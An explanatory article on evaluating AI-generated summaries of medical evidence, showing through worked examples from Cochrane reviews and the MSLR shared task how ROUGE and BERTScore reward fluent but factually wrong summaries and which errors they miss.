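# Scoring generated summaries of scientific evidence: what ROUGE and BERTScore miss, and the alternatives

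## Evidence summaries and how they come to be scored

An evidence summary is a short text that states what a body of studies shows about a question, such as whether a treatment prevents deaths. Medicine depends on these summaries because few doctors have time to read the studies themselves. Sarker, Mollá and Paris (2017), in *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine*, cite research in which finding an answer took more than 30 minutes on average, while doctors usually spent about two minutes. Language models now write evidence summaries alongside human experts. Researchers mostly judge the generated summaries with automatic metrics, which are programs that compare a summary with another text and return a number. The two best known are ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, and BERTScore, which matches words through embeddings (lists of numbers that lie close together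 for words with similar uses). Both measure resemblance, and most of the research on scoring evidence summaries is about the separate question of whether a summary that resembles an expert's also gets the evidence right.

### Inside a systematic review

The expert text usually comes from a systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on a defined question. *Chapter I*, the introduction to the Cochrane handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), describes the main safeguard, a protocol in which reviewers set out in advance which studies will count and how they will handle them. Cochrane is a non-profit network whose reviews are the usual test material for summarisation systems. A full review often takes more than two years from the protocol onwards.

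Cochrane's 2020 review *What are the benefits and risks of giving corticosteroids to pregnant women*, for example, covers 27 trials, with 11,272 women and 11,925 babies, that compared corticosteroids with a placebo or no treatment. Babies born too early often struggle to breathe because their lungs have not matured, and corticosteroid injections given to the mother before the birth help the lungs mature faster.

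A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Fourteen of the steroid trials, covering 9,833 infants, had data on perinatal death (stillbirth, or death in the first 28 days). Pooling them gave a risk ratio of 0.85, meaning that deaths were 0.85 times as frequent with steroids as without. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.77 to 0.93, entirely below 1. Cochrane's logo shows a meta-analysis of the same question. According to Cochrane's *Featured Review*, an interview about the 2020 update, each horizontal line represents one trial, and the diamond represents the combined result.

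The abstract of a Cochrane review ends with a section headed "Authors' conclusions". In the steroid review, this section has three paragraphs. According to the first, which contains no numbers, the evidence supports continued use of a single course, the treatment reduces perinatal death, neonatal death and respiratory distress syndrome, it "probably reduces" bleeding in the brain, and these conclusions apply in both rich and poor settings. The second lists the subgroups, timings and long-term outcomes that need more research, and the third is a request for the investigators of earlier trials to share more of their data. Neither of these last two paragraphs contains a finding about the treatment's effect, but a metric that compares whole texts still counts their wording toward the score.

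One way to analyze such a text is by its PIO elements: the population (pregnant women at risk of giving birth early), the intervention (a course of corticosteroids) and the outcome (such as perinatal death). Doctors often add the comparison, here placebo or no treatment, and write PICO. Another way is by effect direction, which is whether the text reports that a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or left it unchanged. The direction can be hard to determine. For deaths among the mothers, the pooled risk ratio was 1.19, which looks like a 19% increase, but the confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 3.89 and the reviewers concluded that steroids probably make little or no difference.

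Certainty, the remaining idea, covers how strongly the evidence supports a finding and how strongly the summary states it. *Chapter 14* of the Cochrane handbook (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the GRADE system, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers choose a level by looking at risk of bias, disagreement between studies, indirectness (studies that fit the question imperfectly), imprecision and publication bias. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017), one of the organisation's review groups, gives its reviewers a table of standard sentences matched to these levels, with "reduces" for high certainty and "probably reduces" for moderate. In the steroid review, the risk ratio for bleeding in the brain was 0.58, a larger relative reduction than the one for death, but the reviewers qualified it with "probably" because the babies in the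 trials may not have been typical of premature babies. A summary that omits "probably" overstates the evidence, even if almost all its other words are the same.

Human authors make mistakes here too. In *Chapter III* of the handbook, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues tell reviewers to keep results and conclusions consistent across the main text, the abstract and the plain language summary (the version for readers without specialist training). Yet the steroid abstract puts "probably" in front of a finding on birth weight that it grades as high certainty, while the plain language summary presents the same finding as robust. The abstract also gives the number of countries as 20, while the plain language summary gives 21. These inconsistencies are small, but metrics use texts of this kind as the standard of correctness.

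### Many studies, one answer

Summarizing a news article means choosing what to keep from it, but an evidence summary often has to state something that none of its sources contains, such as the pooled figure of 0.85, which no single trial could have reported. The result also depends on which trials are included. *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of imminent preterm birth* quotes the 2017 edition of the steroid review, which had 30 trials and a risk ratio of 0.69 for neonatal death. For the 2020 edition, the reviewers removed six trials that did not meet new criteria for trustworthiness and added a large recent one from poorer countries, and the ratio rose to 0.78. Both editions found fewer deaths with steroids, but the estimated reduction was smaller in 2020.

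Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, call the reviewers' texts critical summaries because the writers have to weigh the trials, recognise when trial authors have spun their results, and emphasise the strongest evidence. (An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, assigns patients to treatments by chance.) Their example is a review of inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that the treatment probably improves lung function and reduces flare-ups, but that they could not pool the trials to estimate the benefit. A model given only the trial abstracts wrote that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against a particular lung infection in these patients, and then called for further trials. Its summary is fluent and on topic, but it names a different outcome, drops the "probably", and omits the failed pooling,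 a fact about the whole set of trials that no single trial report could have supplied.

Studies often appear to disagree with the review that cites them. In *MS2*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) ran a classifier over thousands of reviews and their studies to label each pairing of an intervention with an outcome as "increases", "decreases" or "no change". Only 53.8% of the labels for studies matched those for the review. This figure is rough because the classifier makes mistakes and labels every possible pairing, including interventions and outcomes that nobody studied together, so "no change" accounts for well over half of all labels. Labels drawn at random in the same proportions would agree about 44% of the time. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) compared expert-written conclusions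 with the study whose key sentence shared the most words with each. The effect directions matched only 48% of the time, so repeating the result of the most similar-looking study is a poor way to reach the experts' answer.

### What gets compared with what

An automatic score compares a summary either with a reference summary, which experts wrote for the same studies, or with the source, meaning the studies themselves. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, found that comparison with a reference is the most common approach across research on generated text. However, there is no reference for a question that no team has reviewed yet. Comparison with the source avoids this problem, but when studies conflict, one trial can fully support a sentence that is wrong about the evidence as a whole.

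Researchers also use scores at two levels. At the instance level, they compare single summaries, for example to find the bad ones before a doctor reads them. At the system level, they average each system's scores over many reviews and rank the systems. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a metric that is unreliable on single summaries may still rank systems correctly.

To check a metric, researchers correlate its scores with human ratings or with another metric. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when they rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises. On single summaries, Wang and colleagues measured a Pearson correlation of 0.75 between ROUGE and BERTScore, so the two largely give high scores to the same summaries. A Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of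 scores, so only the order counts. For *n* systems without ties it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the gap between a system's two ranks. The 2023 analysis ranked six systems. ROUGE and BERTScore agreed on four of them and swapped the top two, which gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. With so few systems, moving one can change the correlation a lot. If the best system moves to last place and the other five stay in order, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.14.

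### Two datasets and a leaderboard

Most of this research uses two datasets. One is the Cochrane dataset, which Wallace and colleagues built from 4,528 reviews; later versions have about 4,600. The input is the titles and abstracts of the trials in each review, an average of ten trials per review. The reference summary is the review's Authors' conclusions section, which is about 75 words long.

MS^2, by DeYoung and colleagues, is larger and noisier. They started from 220,000 papers with the phrase "systematic review" in the title or abstract and filtered them down to about 20,000 reviews, which cite 470,000 studies. These reviews have no uniform conclusions section, so a second classifier picked out the sentences that state the overall finding. It left out detailed numbers and recommendations, so the references are more purely about findings than Cochrane's. DeYoung and colleagues checked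 by hand the 4,519 sentences it chose for the test set and corrected 1,109 of them, about a quarter. The training set was too big to check by hand.

Both datasets fed the MSLR shared task of 2022, an open competition in summarising studies for literature reviews. Wang, DeYoung and Wallace (2022), in *Overview of MSLR2022*, report that six teams took part. Each system received the abstracts and had to produce the summary, and a public leaderboard scored the output against hidden references with ROUGE, BERTScore and Delta-EI, a measure of disagreement about effect direction. These are the scores on the Cochrane half, with one of the organisers' own baseline models in the last row:

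| System | ROUGE-L (higher is better) | BERTScore (higher is better) | Delta-EI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciSpace | 0.197 | 0.859 | 0.223 |
| ITTC-2 | 0.184 | 0.876 | 0.220 |
| LED-base-16k | 0.180 | 0.871 | 0.275 |
| ITTC-1 | 0.179 | 0.873 | 0.288 |
| PuneICT | 0.173 | 0.859 | 0.271 |
| LongT5-Pubmed | 0.090 | 0.786 | 0.467 |
| BART baseline | 0.176 | 0.863 | 0.208 |

A different system wins on each metric, and the winner on Delta-EI is the baseline that the teams were trying to beat. The BERTScore ranking also changed when the 2023 analysis recomputed the scores on a sample of the reviews, with slightly different averaging. SciSpace came first among the six systems compared, although it had been last of those six on the leaderboard.

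For the MS^2 half, the organisers submitted the background section of each review as if it were the summary, as a check. The background states the research question but not the answer, yet it scored 0.268 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. The best team scored 0.275, and a BART model trained for the task scored 0.263. Wang and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the task is less about summarising than about synthesis, and that word overlap is not enough to judge it.

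### Why researchers score by machine anyway

The cost of human evaluation is part of the reason summaries are scored automatically. Wallace and colleagues paid nearly $2,000 to have people with medical training rate the output of five systems on 100 reviews, and spent a good deal of their own time on instructions and training for the raters. A team that changes its model every week cannot repeat that for each version. The shared task's scoring took a few hours and did not need raters with medical training.

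Automatic metrics also appeal to researchers because their scores are repeatable, whereas human raters can disagree. Wallace and colleagues tried out three medically trained raters and kept one, because the other two gave high marks even to summaries that plainly contradicted the reference. On a later sample, that rater and a doctor on the team agreed about factual accuracy barely more often than chance would produce. A program gives the same texts the same score every time, and the Allen Institute for AI's *MSLR Shared Task* repository gives entrants the script that the leaderboard runs. Researchers lose some of this advantage when they don't report which implementation they used, because different versions can give different scores. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, of which 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human raters. ROUGE was one of the two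 most common metrics, and nearly 63% of the papers that used it gave no details of the implementation. For about three quarters of all the metrics they recorded, they found no stated reason for the choice.

Researchers still use ROUGE and similar scores to evaluate newer models. In *ScholarSum*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) present a system in which one language model drafts a summary of a scientific paper and another reviews it for unsupported content. Their stated aim is faithfulness to the source, but they report their main results in ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, a relative of ROUGE that also credits synonyms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) use such scores as a proxy for hallucination, meaning content that departs from the source text. They had six models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology under seven different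 prompts and measured how closely each of the 336 summaries matched its abstract. Repeating sentences from the abstract in the prompt raised the word-overlap scores significantly, even when the sentences were picked at random. The increase could equally mean that the models invented fewer claims or that they copied more, and overlap scores cannot distinguish between the two. Both studies deal with single papers, so they show what is normal in scientific summarisation generally rather than in work on reviews.

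## How ROUGE and BERTScore compute a score

Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore checks whether a summary is true. The arithmetic behind both is simple enough to follow by hand, and doing so for a single sentence shows which errors lower the score a lot and which barely change it.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Lin (2004) designed it as a family of scores. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. For n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) of any length, the formulas are:

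recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = matching n-grams / n-grams in the summary

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's n-grams that appear in the reference. F is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. The number of matches for an n-gram is the smaller of its counts in the two texts, so a summary that repeats "diabetes" ten times gets only one match if the reference uses the word once. With *m* matches, *r* n-grams in the reference and *s* in the summary, F simplifies to 2*m* / (*r* + *s*).

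ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall divides that length by the number of words in the reference, and precision divides it by the number of words in the summary.

Suppose the reference is "metformin reduced blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes", which has nine words and eight word pairs. A false summary copies it but changes "reduced" to "increased". A true summary puts the finding in other words: "pregnant patients whose diabetes began in pregnancy had lower sugar levels on metformin". These are their F scores:

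| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with "increased" for "reduced" | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| True paraphrase | 0.27 | 0 | 0.09 |

The false summary keeps eight of the reference's nine words, in order, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 8/9. The changed word belongs to two of the eight word pairs. The other six match, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 6/8. The paraphrase has 13 words and shares only "diabetes", "in" and "metformin" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 3 / (9 + 13), or 0.27. It shares no pairs, and its ROUGE-2 is 0. Because the three shared words appear in the opposite order, the longest common subsequence is one word and ROUGE-L is 0.09.

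A false word lowers the score even less in a longer text. Changing one word in a typical 75-word Cochrane conclusion lowers ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.99, whether the word is "the" or the verb that states the finding.

Lin intended the longer n-grams to estimate fluency, reasoning that a summary that reproduces an expert's word sequences probably reads well. But the metformin paraphrase is ordinary English and scores zero on ROUGE-2 because it shares no word pairs with the reference. Lin illustrated the purpose of ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give both candidates the same score, since both contain "police" and "the gunman". The longest common subsequence has three words for the first candidate and two for the second, so their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50. ROUGE-L can therefore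 penalize some reversals of who did what to whom, but it also penalizes a paraphrase that merely puts the patients before the drug.

The score also depends on whether recall, precision or F is used. A summary that uses the reference's wording to say that metformin reduced blood glucose, and again to say that it increased it, has perfect recall. Its precision is 0.50 and its F score is 0.67, still more than twice that of the true paraphrase. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) point out in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that recall may not penalise a summary for being too long, while precision favours short summaries that leave things out.

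Rudd and colleagues use a reference summary of the Apollo 11 mission as an example. One candidate follows the reference closely but says that the astronauts landed on Mars and collected Martian samples. Another correctly describes the Moon landing in different words. Rudd and colleagues say that the Mars version would score higher, but they give no figures. Counting the matches, with punctuation removed, gives a ROUGE-1 F score of 0.68 for the Mars version and 0.45 for the correct paraphrase. A third candidate says only that Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon. Rudd and colleagues suggest that a recall-oriented score might treat it reasonably well, but its recall is only 0.21. Its precision is 0.92, which gives an F score of 0.35. The last candidate, an irrelevant sentence about aircraft design, gets an F score of 0.17.

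ROUGE is useful here because it ranks the irrelevant text last and the full paraphrase above the one-sentence version, which leaves out most of the content. Rudd and colleagues recommend it for summaries that have to contain particular terms, and a summary of the steroid trials that never mentions death or breathing problems would lose points. ROUGE fails when a summary is on topic and uses the right vocabulary but reports the wrong result. This is the most important kind of error to catch, because current language models rarely wander off topic.

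### Settings that change a ROUGE score

ROUGE programs differ in how they define a word. Many offer stemming, which strips endings so that "reduced", "reduces" and "reducing" all become "reduc". The summary "metformin reduces blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes" gets 1 on ROUGE-1 with stemming but 0.89 without it, the same score as the false summary with "increased".

Stemming removes an unfair penalty for tense, but it can also raise the score of a false summary. The contradictory summary "Metformin did not reduce blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes" scores 0.80 without stemming, because "reduce" and "reduced" are different strings. With stemming it scores 0.90, slightly more than the version with "increased".

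Tokenisation, the splitting of text into units, can matter even more. Suppose both metformin sentences begin with a capital letter and end with a full stop, and the program splits only at spaces. "Metformin" at the start of the reference no longer matches "metformin." at the end of the paraphrase, and "diabetes." no longer matches "diabetes". Only "in" still matches, so the paraphrase's score drops from 0.27 to 0.09. The false summary still scores 0.89 because its capital letter and full stop are in the same places as the reference's.

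Some programs turn every punctuation mark into a space, which splits a risk ratio of 0.85 into "0" and "85". A summary that wrongly gives the ratio as 0.58 then gets half the credit for that number because the "0" matches, whereas it would get none from a program that keeps decimals whole. Neither approach measures how far apart the two numbers are.

Some researchers also remove stop words, common words such as "in" and "with" that carry little content. This lowers the scores for the metformin sentences only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86 for the false summary and from 0.27 to 0.25 for the paraphrase. The effect can be serious if the stop word list includes "no" and "not", as many general-purpose lists do, because the program then deletes the negation before it compares the texts.

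A program can compute ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences by treating each text as one long sequence or by comparing the texts sentence by sentence. Suppose a summary contains the reference's two sentences word for word but in reverse order, and the sentences are equally long and share no words. The first method gives 0.50 and the second gives 1. Papers use the name ROUGE-L for both, although some software calls the sentence-by-sentence version ROUGE-Lsum.

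These differences matter more because most of the ROUGE papers that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed did not state their settings, so a reader usually cannot tell how stemming or punctuation was handled. The top three systems on the Cochrane leaderboard are within 0.017 of one another on ROUGE-L. One script scored all of them, so that gap reflects differences in their output, but a gap of the same size between scores from two papers could come entirely from differences in scoring software.

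### Matching words by their embeddings

BERTScore is meant to handle paraphrase better than ROUGE does. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example reference "people like foreign cars". A metric that counts matching words scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. Their ROUGE-1 F scores would be 0.44 and 0.25.

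BERTScore first passes each text through BERT or a similar language model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each. These embeddings are contextual, meaning that the same word gets different vectors in different sentences, as "cold" does in "cold weather" and "cold virus".

BERTScore then compares every token in the reference with every token in the summary. It measures their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The result is a table with a row for each reference token and a column for each summary token. Next comes greedy matching, in which each token takes its most similar partner in the other text, even if another token has already taken the same one. For reference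 tokens *x* and summary tokens *y*, *r* and *s* in number, the scores are:

recall: *R* = (1/*r*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

precision: *P* = (1/*s*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Recall is therefore the average of each row's highest value, and precision is the average of each column's. If identical words had a similarity of 1 and all other pairs had 0, the result would be almost the same as ROUGE-1. BERTScore handles paraphrases better only because it can give different words a similarity between 0 and 1.

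Here is part of the table for the false metformin summary. It uses invented similarities to show the method. Real ones would depend on the model.

| Reference ↓ / Summary → | metformin | increased | blood | glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | **0.97** | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| reduced | 0.84 | **0.92** | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| blood | 0.83 | 0.82 | **0.98** | 0.89 |
| glucose | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | **0.98** |

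The closest match for "reduced" is "increased", at a similarity of 0.92. If the other five words each match their copies at 0.99, the nine best values add up to 8.80, and recall is 8.80/9, or 0.978. The columns give the same precision, so F is also 0.978. Replacing "increased" with the correct synonym "decreased", at an invented similarity of 0.96, raises F to 0.982. On these numbers, a true summary scores 0.004 higher than its opposite. If the true paraphrase had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.88, its F score would be 0.89, well below the false summary's 0.978.

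Models such as BERT are usually trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words around them. Both "reduced" and "increased" fit the gap in "metformin ___ blood glucose". They have the same grammatical form, appear next to the same kinds of words and describe a change in a measurement, so training tends to give them similar vectors. Similar use helps identify synonyms, but opposites are also used in similar ways. Averaging then shrinks any remaining difference. A loss of 0.07 on one token lowers the average over 75 tokens by only about 0.001.

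Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of false match on sentence pairs from a dataset called PAWS. Many of the pairs contain nearly the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A good metric should score pairs like these, whose meanings differ, lower than true paraphrases. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true paraphrase outscores a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. On ordinary question pairs from Quora, ROUGE-L got 0.740 and BERTScore's F got 0.761. On the PAWS pairs, ROUGE-L fell to 0.536, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, and BERTScore's F fell to 0.685.

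BERTScore detects differences in word order much better than ROUGE, because a token's embedding changes with its position and neighbours. It still gave the higher score to the pair with different meanings in about three comparisons out of ten. A BERT classifier trained on such pairs reached 0.831, which suggests that the model can represent much of the relevant difference but that averaging cosine similarities fails to capture it. The test did not cover words replaced by their opposites.

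BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. Each token's weight is its inverse document frequency, which is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. With natural logarithms, a token in 10 of 1,000 references has a weight of 4.6, and one in 900 has a weight of 0.1. Recall then becomes a weighted average of the best similarities. In medical summaries, this gives names of drugs and diseases more weight than common words like "with". But it would probably also make effect direction count for less, because "reduced", "increased" and "no" occur in a great many conclusions about treatments. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped slightly with translations and sometimes did not help, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

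Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore for machine translation and image captioning, and it did well on both. On single translated sentences, it agreed with human judges more closely than BLEU, translation's equivalent of ROUGE. On captions, its performance depended heavily on whether recall, precision or F was used. Across twelve captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, while the correlation was only 0.32 for F and slightly negative for precision. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single configuration was best everywhere and advised users to consider their own domain. Success with translations is also weak evidence that the metric works for evidence summaries, because a translation has to say the same thing as its reference, sentence by sentence, while two good conclusions about the same trials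 can differ much more in what they mention.

### Why the scores crowd together

BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but almost all scores fall in a small part of that range. On the Cochrane leaderboard, six of the seven systems were within 0.017 of one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the geometry of the embeddings, which tend to point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words have a fairly high cosine similarity. Greedy matching raises the lowest scores further because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text.

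Their remedy is baseline rescaling. For each language and model, they scored a million random pairs of sentences from the web and averaged the results to get a baseline *b* for unrelated texts. The rescaled score is (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), so an average random pair gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. With a baseline of 0.83, for example, the false metformin summary goes from 0.978 to 0.87, the version with "decreased" from 0.982 to 0.90, and the paraphrase from 0.89 to 0.35.

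Rescaling makes the differences between scores look larger but keeps their order, because it is linear. Zhang and colleagues present it only as a way to make scores easier to read. It cannot make a metric better at telling true summaries from false ones. It also makes results harder to compare across papers, because the same summary can score 0.89 before rescaling and 0.35 after.

Unrelated medical conclusions should score above zero, the baseline for random web sentences, for two reasons. Two Cochrane conclusions about different drugs still share words such as "trials", "evidence" and "participants", and each token has around 75 possible matches instead of the twenty or so in a typical sentence. Pairing each summary with the conclusion of a different review would give a more informative minimum.

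### Deleting half a policy brief

In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested both metrics on policy briefs, short documents that explain a scientific paper to policymakers. They compared a small Llama model's brief about central banks and climate risk with the published expert brief. They then deleted the model's text section by section from the end, recomputing BERTScore after each deletion.

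| What remained | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brief | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Without policy implications | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Without implications and methods | 0.883 | 0.855 | 0.869 |
| Title and policy problem | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.849 |
| Title only | 0.874 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

Deleting two of the brief's four sections raised its F score slightly. The deleted sections included the policy implications, arguably the part that matters most to a policymaker. The title alone scored only 0.038 below the full brief.

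Precision rose because the remaining words matched the expert brief slightly better on average than the deleted ones had. In the first two steps, this rise outweighed the change in recall. Recall eventually fell from 0.860 to 0.784, but F, which averages precision and recall, hides much of that fall. Looking at recall separately is therefore a better way to detect omissions with BERTScore.

The raw scores also make the metric look less sensitive than it is. Rescaled with the same illustrative baseline of 0.83, the full brief would score 0.20 and the title about −0.02, so the title would count as no more similar to the expert brief than two random sentences are to each other. The half-deleted brief's result is a more serious problem for the metric, because no rescaling can put that brief below the full one.

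Wu and colleagues used ROUGE to compare the five policy implications from the expert brief with a reworded version. The F scores were 0.41 for ROUGE-1, 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and 0.23 for ROUGE-L. They describe the two versions as identical in meaning, which slightly overstates the match. The original says central banks' actions have less to do with a country's "underlying economic risks", while the rewrite says "economic fundamentals", a broader idea. A reader would still take much the same five points from both versions, but the rewording removed more than half of the ROUGE-1 score.

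Both tests used a single brief about a single paper, so they show that these failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they do. It is also hard to judge whether 0.41 is low without knowing what good summaries normally score.

### How experts score against each other

*Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) provides such a comparison. Some journals ask review authors to annotate important references with a sentence or so on what each paper showed. Lyu and Ke collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly about highly cited papers in biology and medicine. Different researchers had often described the same paper. In those cases, Lyu and Ke picked one note at random as the reference, scored the others against it, and averaged the results over ten rounds. They also had five language models write similar notes from the papers' abstracts, and scored those against the researchers' notes.

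| Writer | Average length in words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 25 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.882 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.870 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.859 |

When two experts describe the same paper, one description scores only about 0.27 on ROUGE-1 and 0.07 on ROUGE-2 against the other. By this standard, the 0.41 for the reworded policy implications is high, and the true metformin paraphrase's 0.27 is better than it looks against the maximum of 1. The false metformin summary, at 0.89, is far closer to its reference than one expert's description usually is to another's. A very high ROUGE score is therefore mainly a sign of copied wording.

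The notes are an imperfect guide to evidence summaries because they are much shorter than a Cochrane conclusion and their writers cited the paper for different reasons. One might mention it for its method and another for its result. Two review teams that summarised the same trials under Cochrane's rules would probably agree more than the note writers did.

The gaps between the models are small and hard to interpret, because differences in length probably account for part of them. Gemma 3 is within 0.01 of the researchers on ROUGE-1 and within 0.001 on BERTScore, but it is also the only model that kept close to the length Lyu and Ke asked for. Extra words lower precision and therefore F, and the scores mostly fall as the notes get longer, although a few runaway outputs inflate Qwen3's average length.

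Using several references makes a score depend less on one expert's wording. Rudd and colleagues recommend this for metrics based on word overlap. Zhang and colleagues did it for image captions, comparing each caption with about five human ones and keeping the highest score. The Cochrane dataset has only one reference per review, so a system's score depends on matching one team's wording.

Using the source as the reference distorts scores in a different way. When Lyu and Ke scored all the notes against the papers' abstracts, the researchers' notes scored lowest on both metrics, with 0.14 on ROUGE-1 and 0.841 on BERTScore. The best model on ROUGE-1, gpt-oss, scored 0.34. The researchers used more words of their own, and they may have drawn on the full paper, which the models did not have. Length also limits ROUGE-1. Against an abstract of average length, 192 words, a 25-word note made up entirely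 of words from the abstract could score at most 2 × 25 / (25 + 192), or 0.23, while a 62-word note could score 0.49.

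## Factual errors that similarity scores do not register

ROUGE penalizes a false word no more than a harmless synonym, and BERTScore may penalize the false word less. How much this matters depends on which errors language models make. Researchers who read generated evidence summaries closely keep finding the same kinds of errors, most of which involve only a word or two.

### The errors and how many words they take

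Otmakhova and colleagues (2022), in *The patient is more dead than alive*, had human raters judge several aspects of a summary's accuracy separately. According to Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful AI in Medicine*, these included the correctness of the PICO elements, the correctness of the effect direction, and modality, which is the strength of the claim. A summary can be right on one aspect and wrong on another. The generated summary about inhaled antibiotics, for example, had the right patients and treatment but the wrong outcome. The same group's later categories include "strong claim", "no evidence" and "no claim". It is sensible to keep "no evidence" separate, because a writer can easily shorten "there is no evidence that the drug works" to "the drug does not work", which is a different finding.

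In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked specialists to explain every low mark they gave a summary, then sorted the explanations into types of error. Misinterpretation errors are either contradictions of the source or differences in certainty between the summary and the source, which the paper calls a certainty illusion. Fabricated errors are statements that the source neither supports nor refutes. Attribute errors are invented, omitted or distorted details, such as the type of patient or the number of trials.

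The table shows how much such errors lower the score of a summary that otherwise copies a 75-word conclusion exactly. All rows except the last follow examples from Tang and colleagues, with simplified wording. The scores come from the ROUGE-1 formula.

| Error | Change to the text | ROUGE-1 F |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed effect | "clear" replaces "negligible" | 0.99 |
| Understated certainty | "low" replaces "moderate" | 0.99 |
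| Wrong number of trials | "four" replaces "two" | 0.99 |
| Population too broad | the word for the type of dementia disappears | 0.99 |
| Population too narrow | "recent" and "severe" appear | 0.99 |
| Invented outcomes | "and improves satisfaction and quality of life" appears | 0.96 |
| Omitted finding | a sentence of 20 words disappears | 0.85 |

Real summaries copy much less, which makes the problem worse. If the reference has "lowered mortality" and the summary has "reduced deaths", the word "reduced" adds nothing to the score. Changing it to "increased" therefore doesn't lower the score, and raises it if the reference uses "increased" elsewhere, perhaps about a side effect.

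### Wrong patients, treatments and outcomes

The dementia error in the table comes from a review of antipsychotic drugs. The summary left out which type of dementia the patients had, so its conclusion seemed to apply to every type. The invented outcomes come from a review of exercise for chronic neck pain. According to the summary, exercise could improve patients' satisfaction and quality of life, but the review's abstract mentions neither.

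Models also lose details about age. For *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) collected 44 systematic reviews, each limited to children, adults or older adults, along with around 1,200 underlying studies. Three models summarised the studies' abstracts, and the researchers compared the age terms in each summary with those in the published review. Summaries about adults kept the fewest correct terms and had the most invented ones.

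Their results also contain some evidence in favour of similarity scores. The measure they designed for age terms had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with BLEU and 0.92 with BERTScore, so the summaries that handled age better also tended to resemble the published abstracts more. This could easily happen if some models are worse at the whole task. The correlations do not show that BERTScore would fall much if a summary's only error were "children" in place of "adults".

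### Reversed effects

In the same dementia review, the drugs had a negligible effect on psychosis, but a generated summary presented them as effective. Such errors were common in early systems. DeYoung and colleagues, as cited by Xie and colleagues, found that only 54% of summaries from BART-based models agreed with the original review on the direction of the effect.

Recent systems still make these errors. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares conclusions written by AI agents with those of Cochrane reviews and includes a manual analysis of 30 of them. Wrong effect directions were a recurring fault. The analysis was meant to explain why conclusions were contradictory or incomplete, so it does not show how often current systems get the direction wrong.

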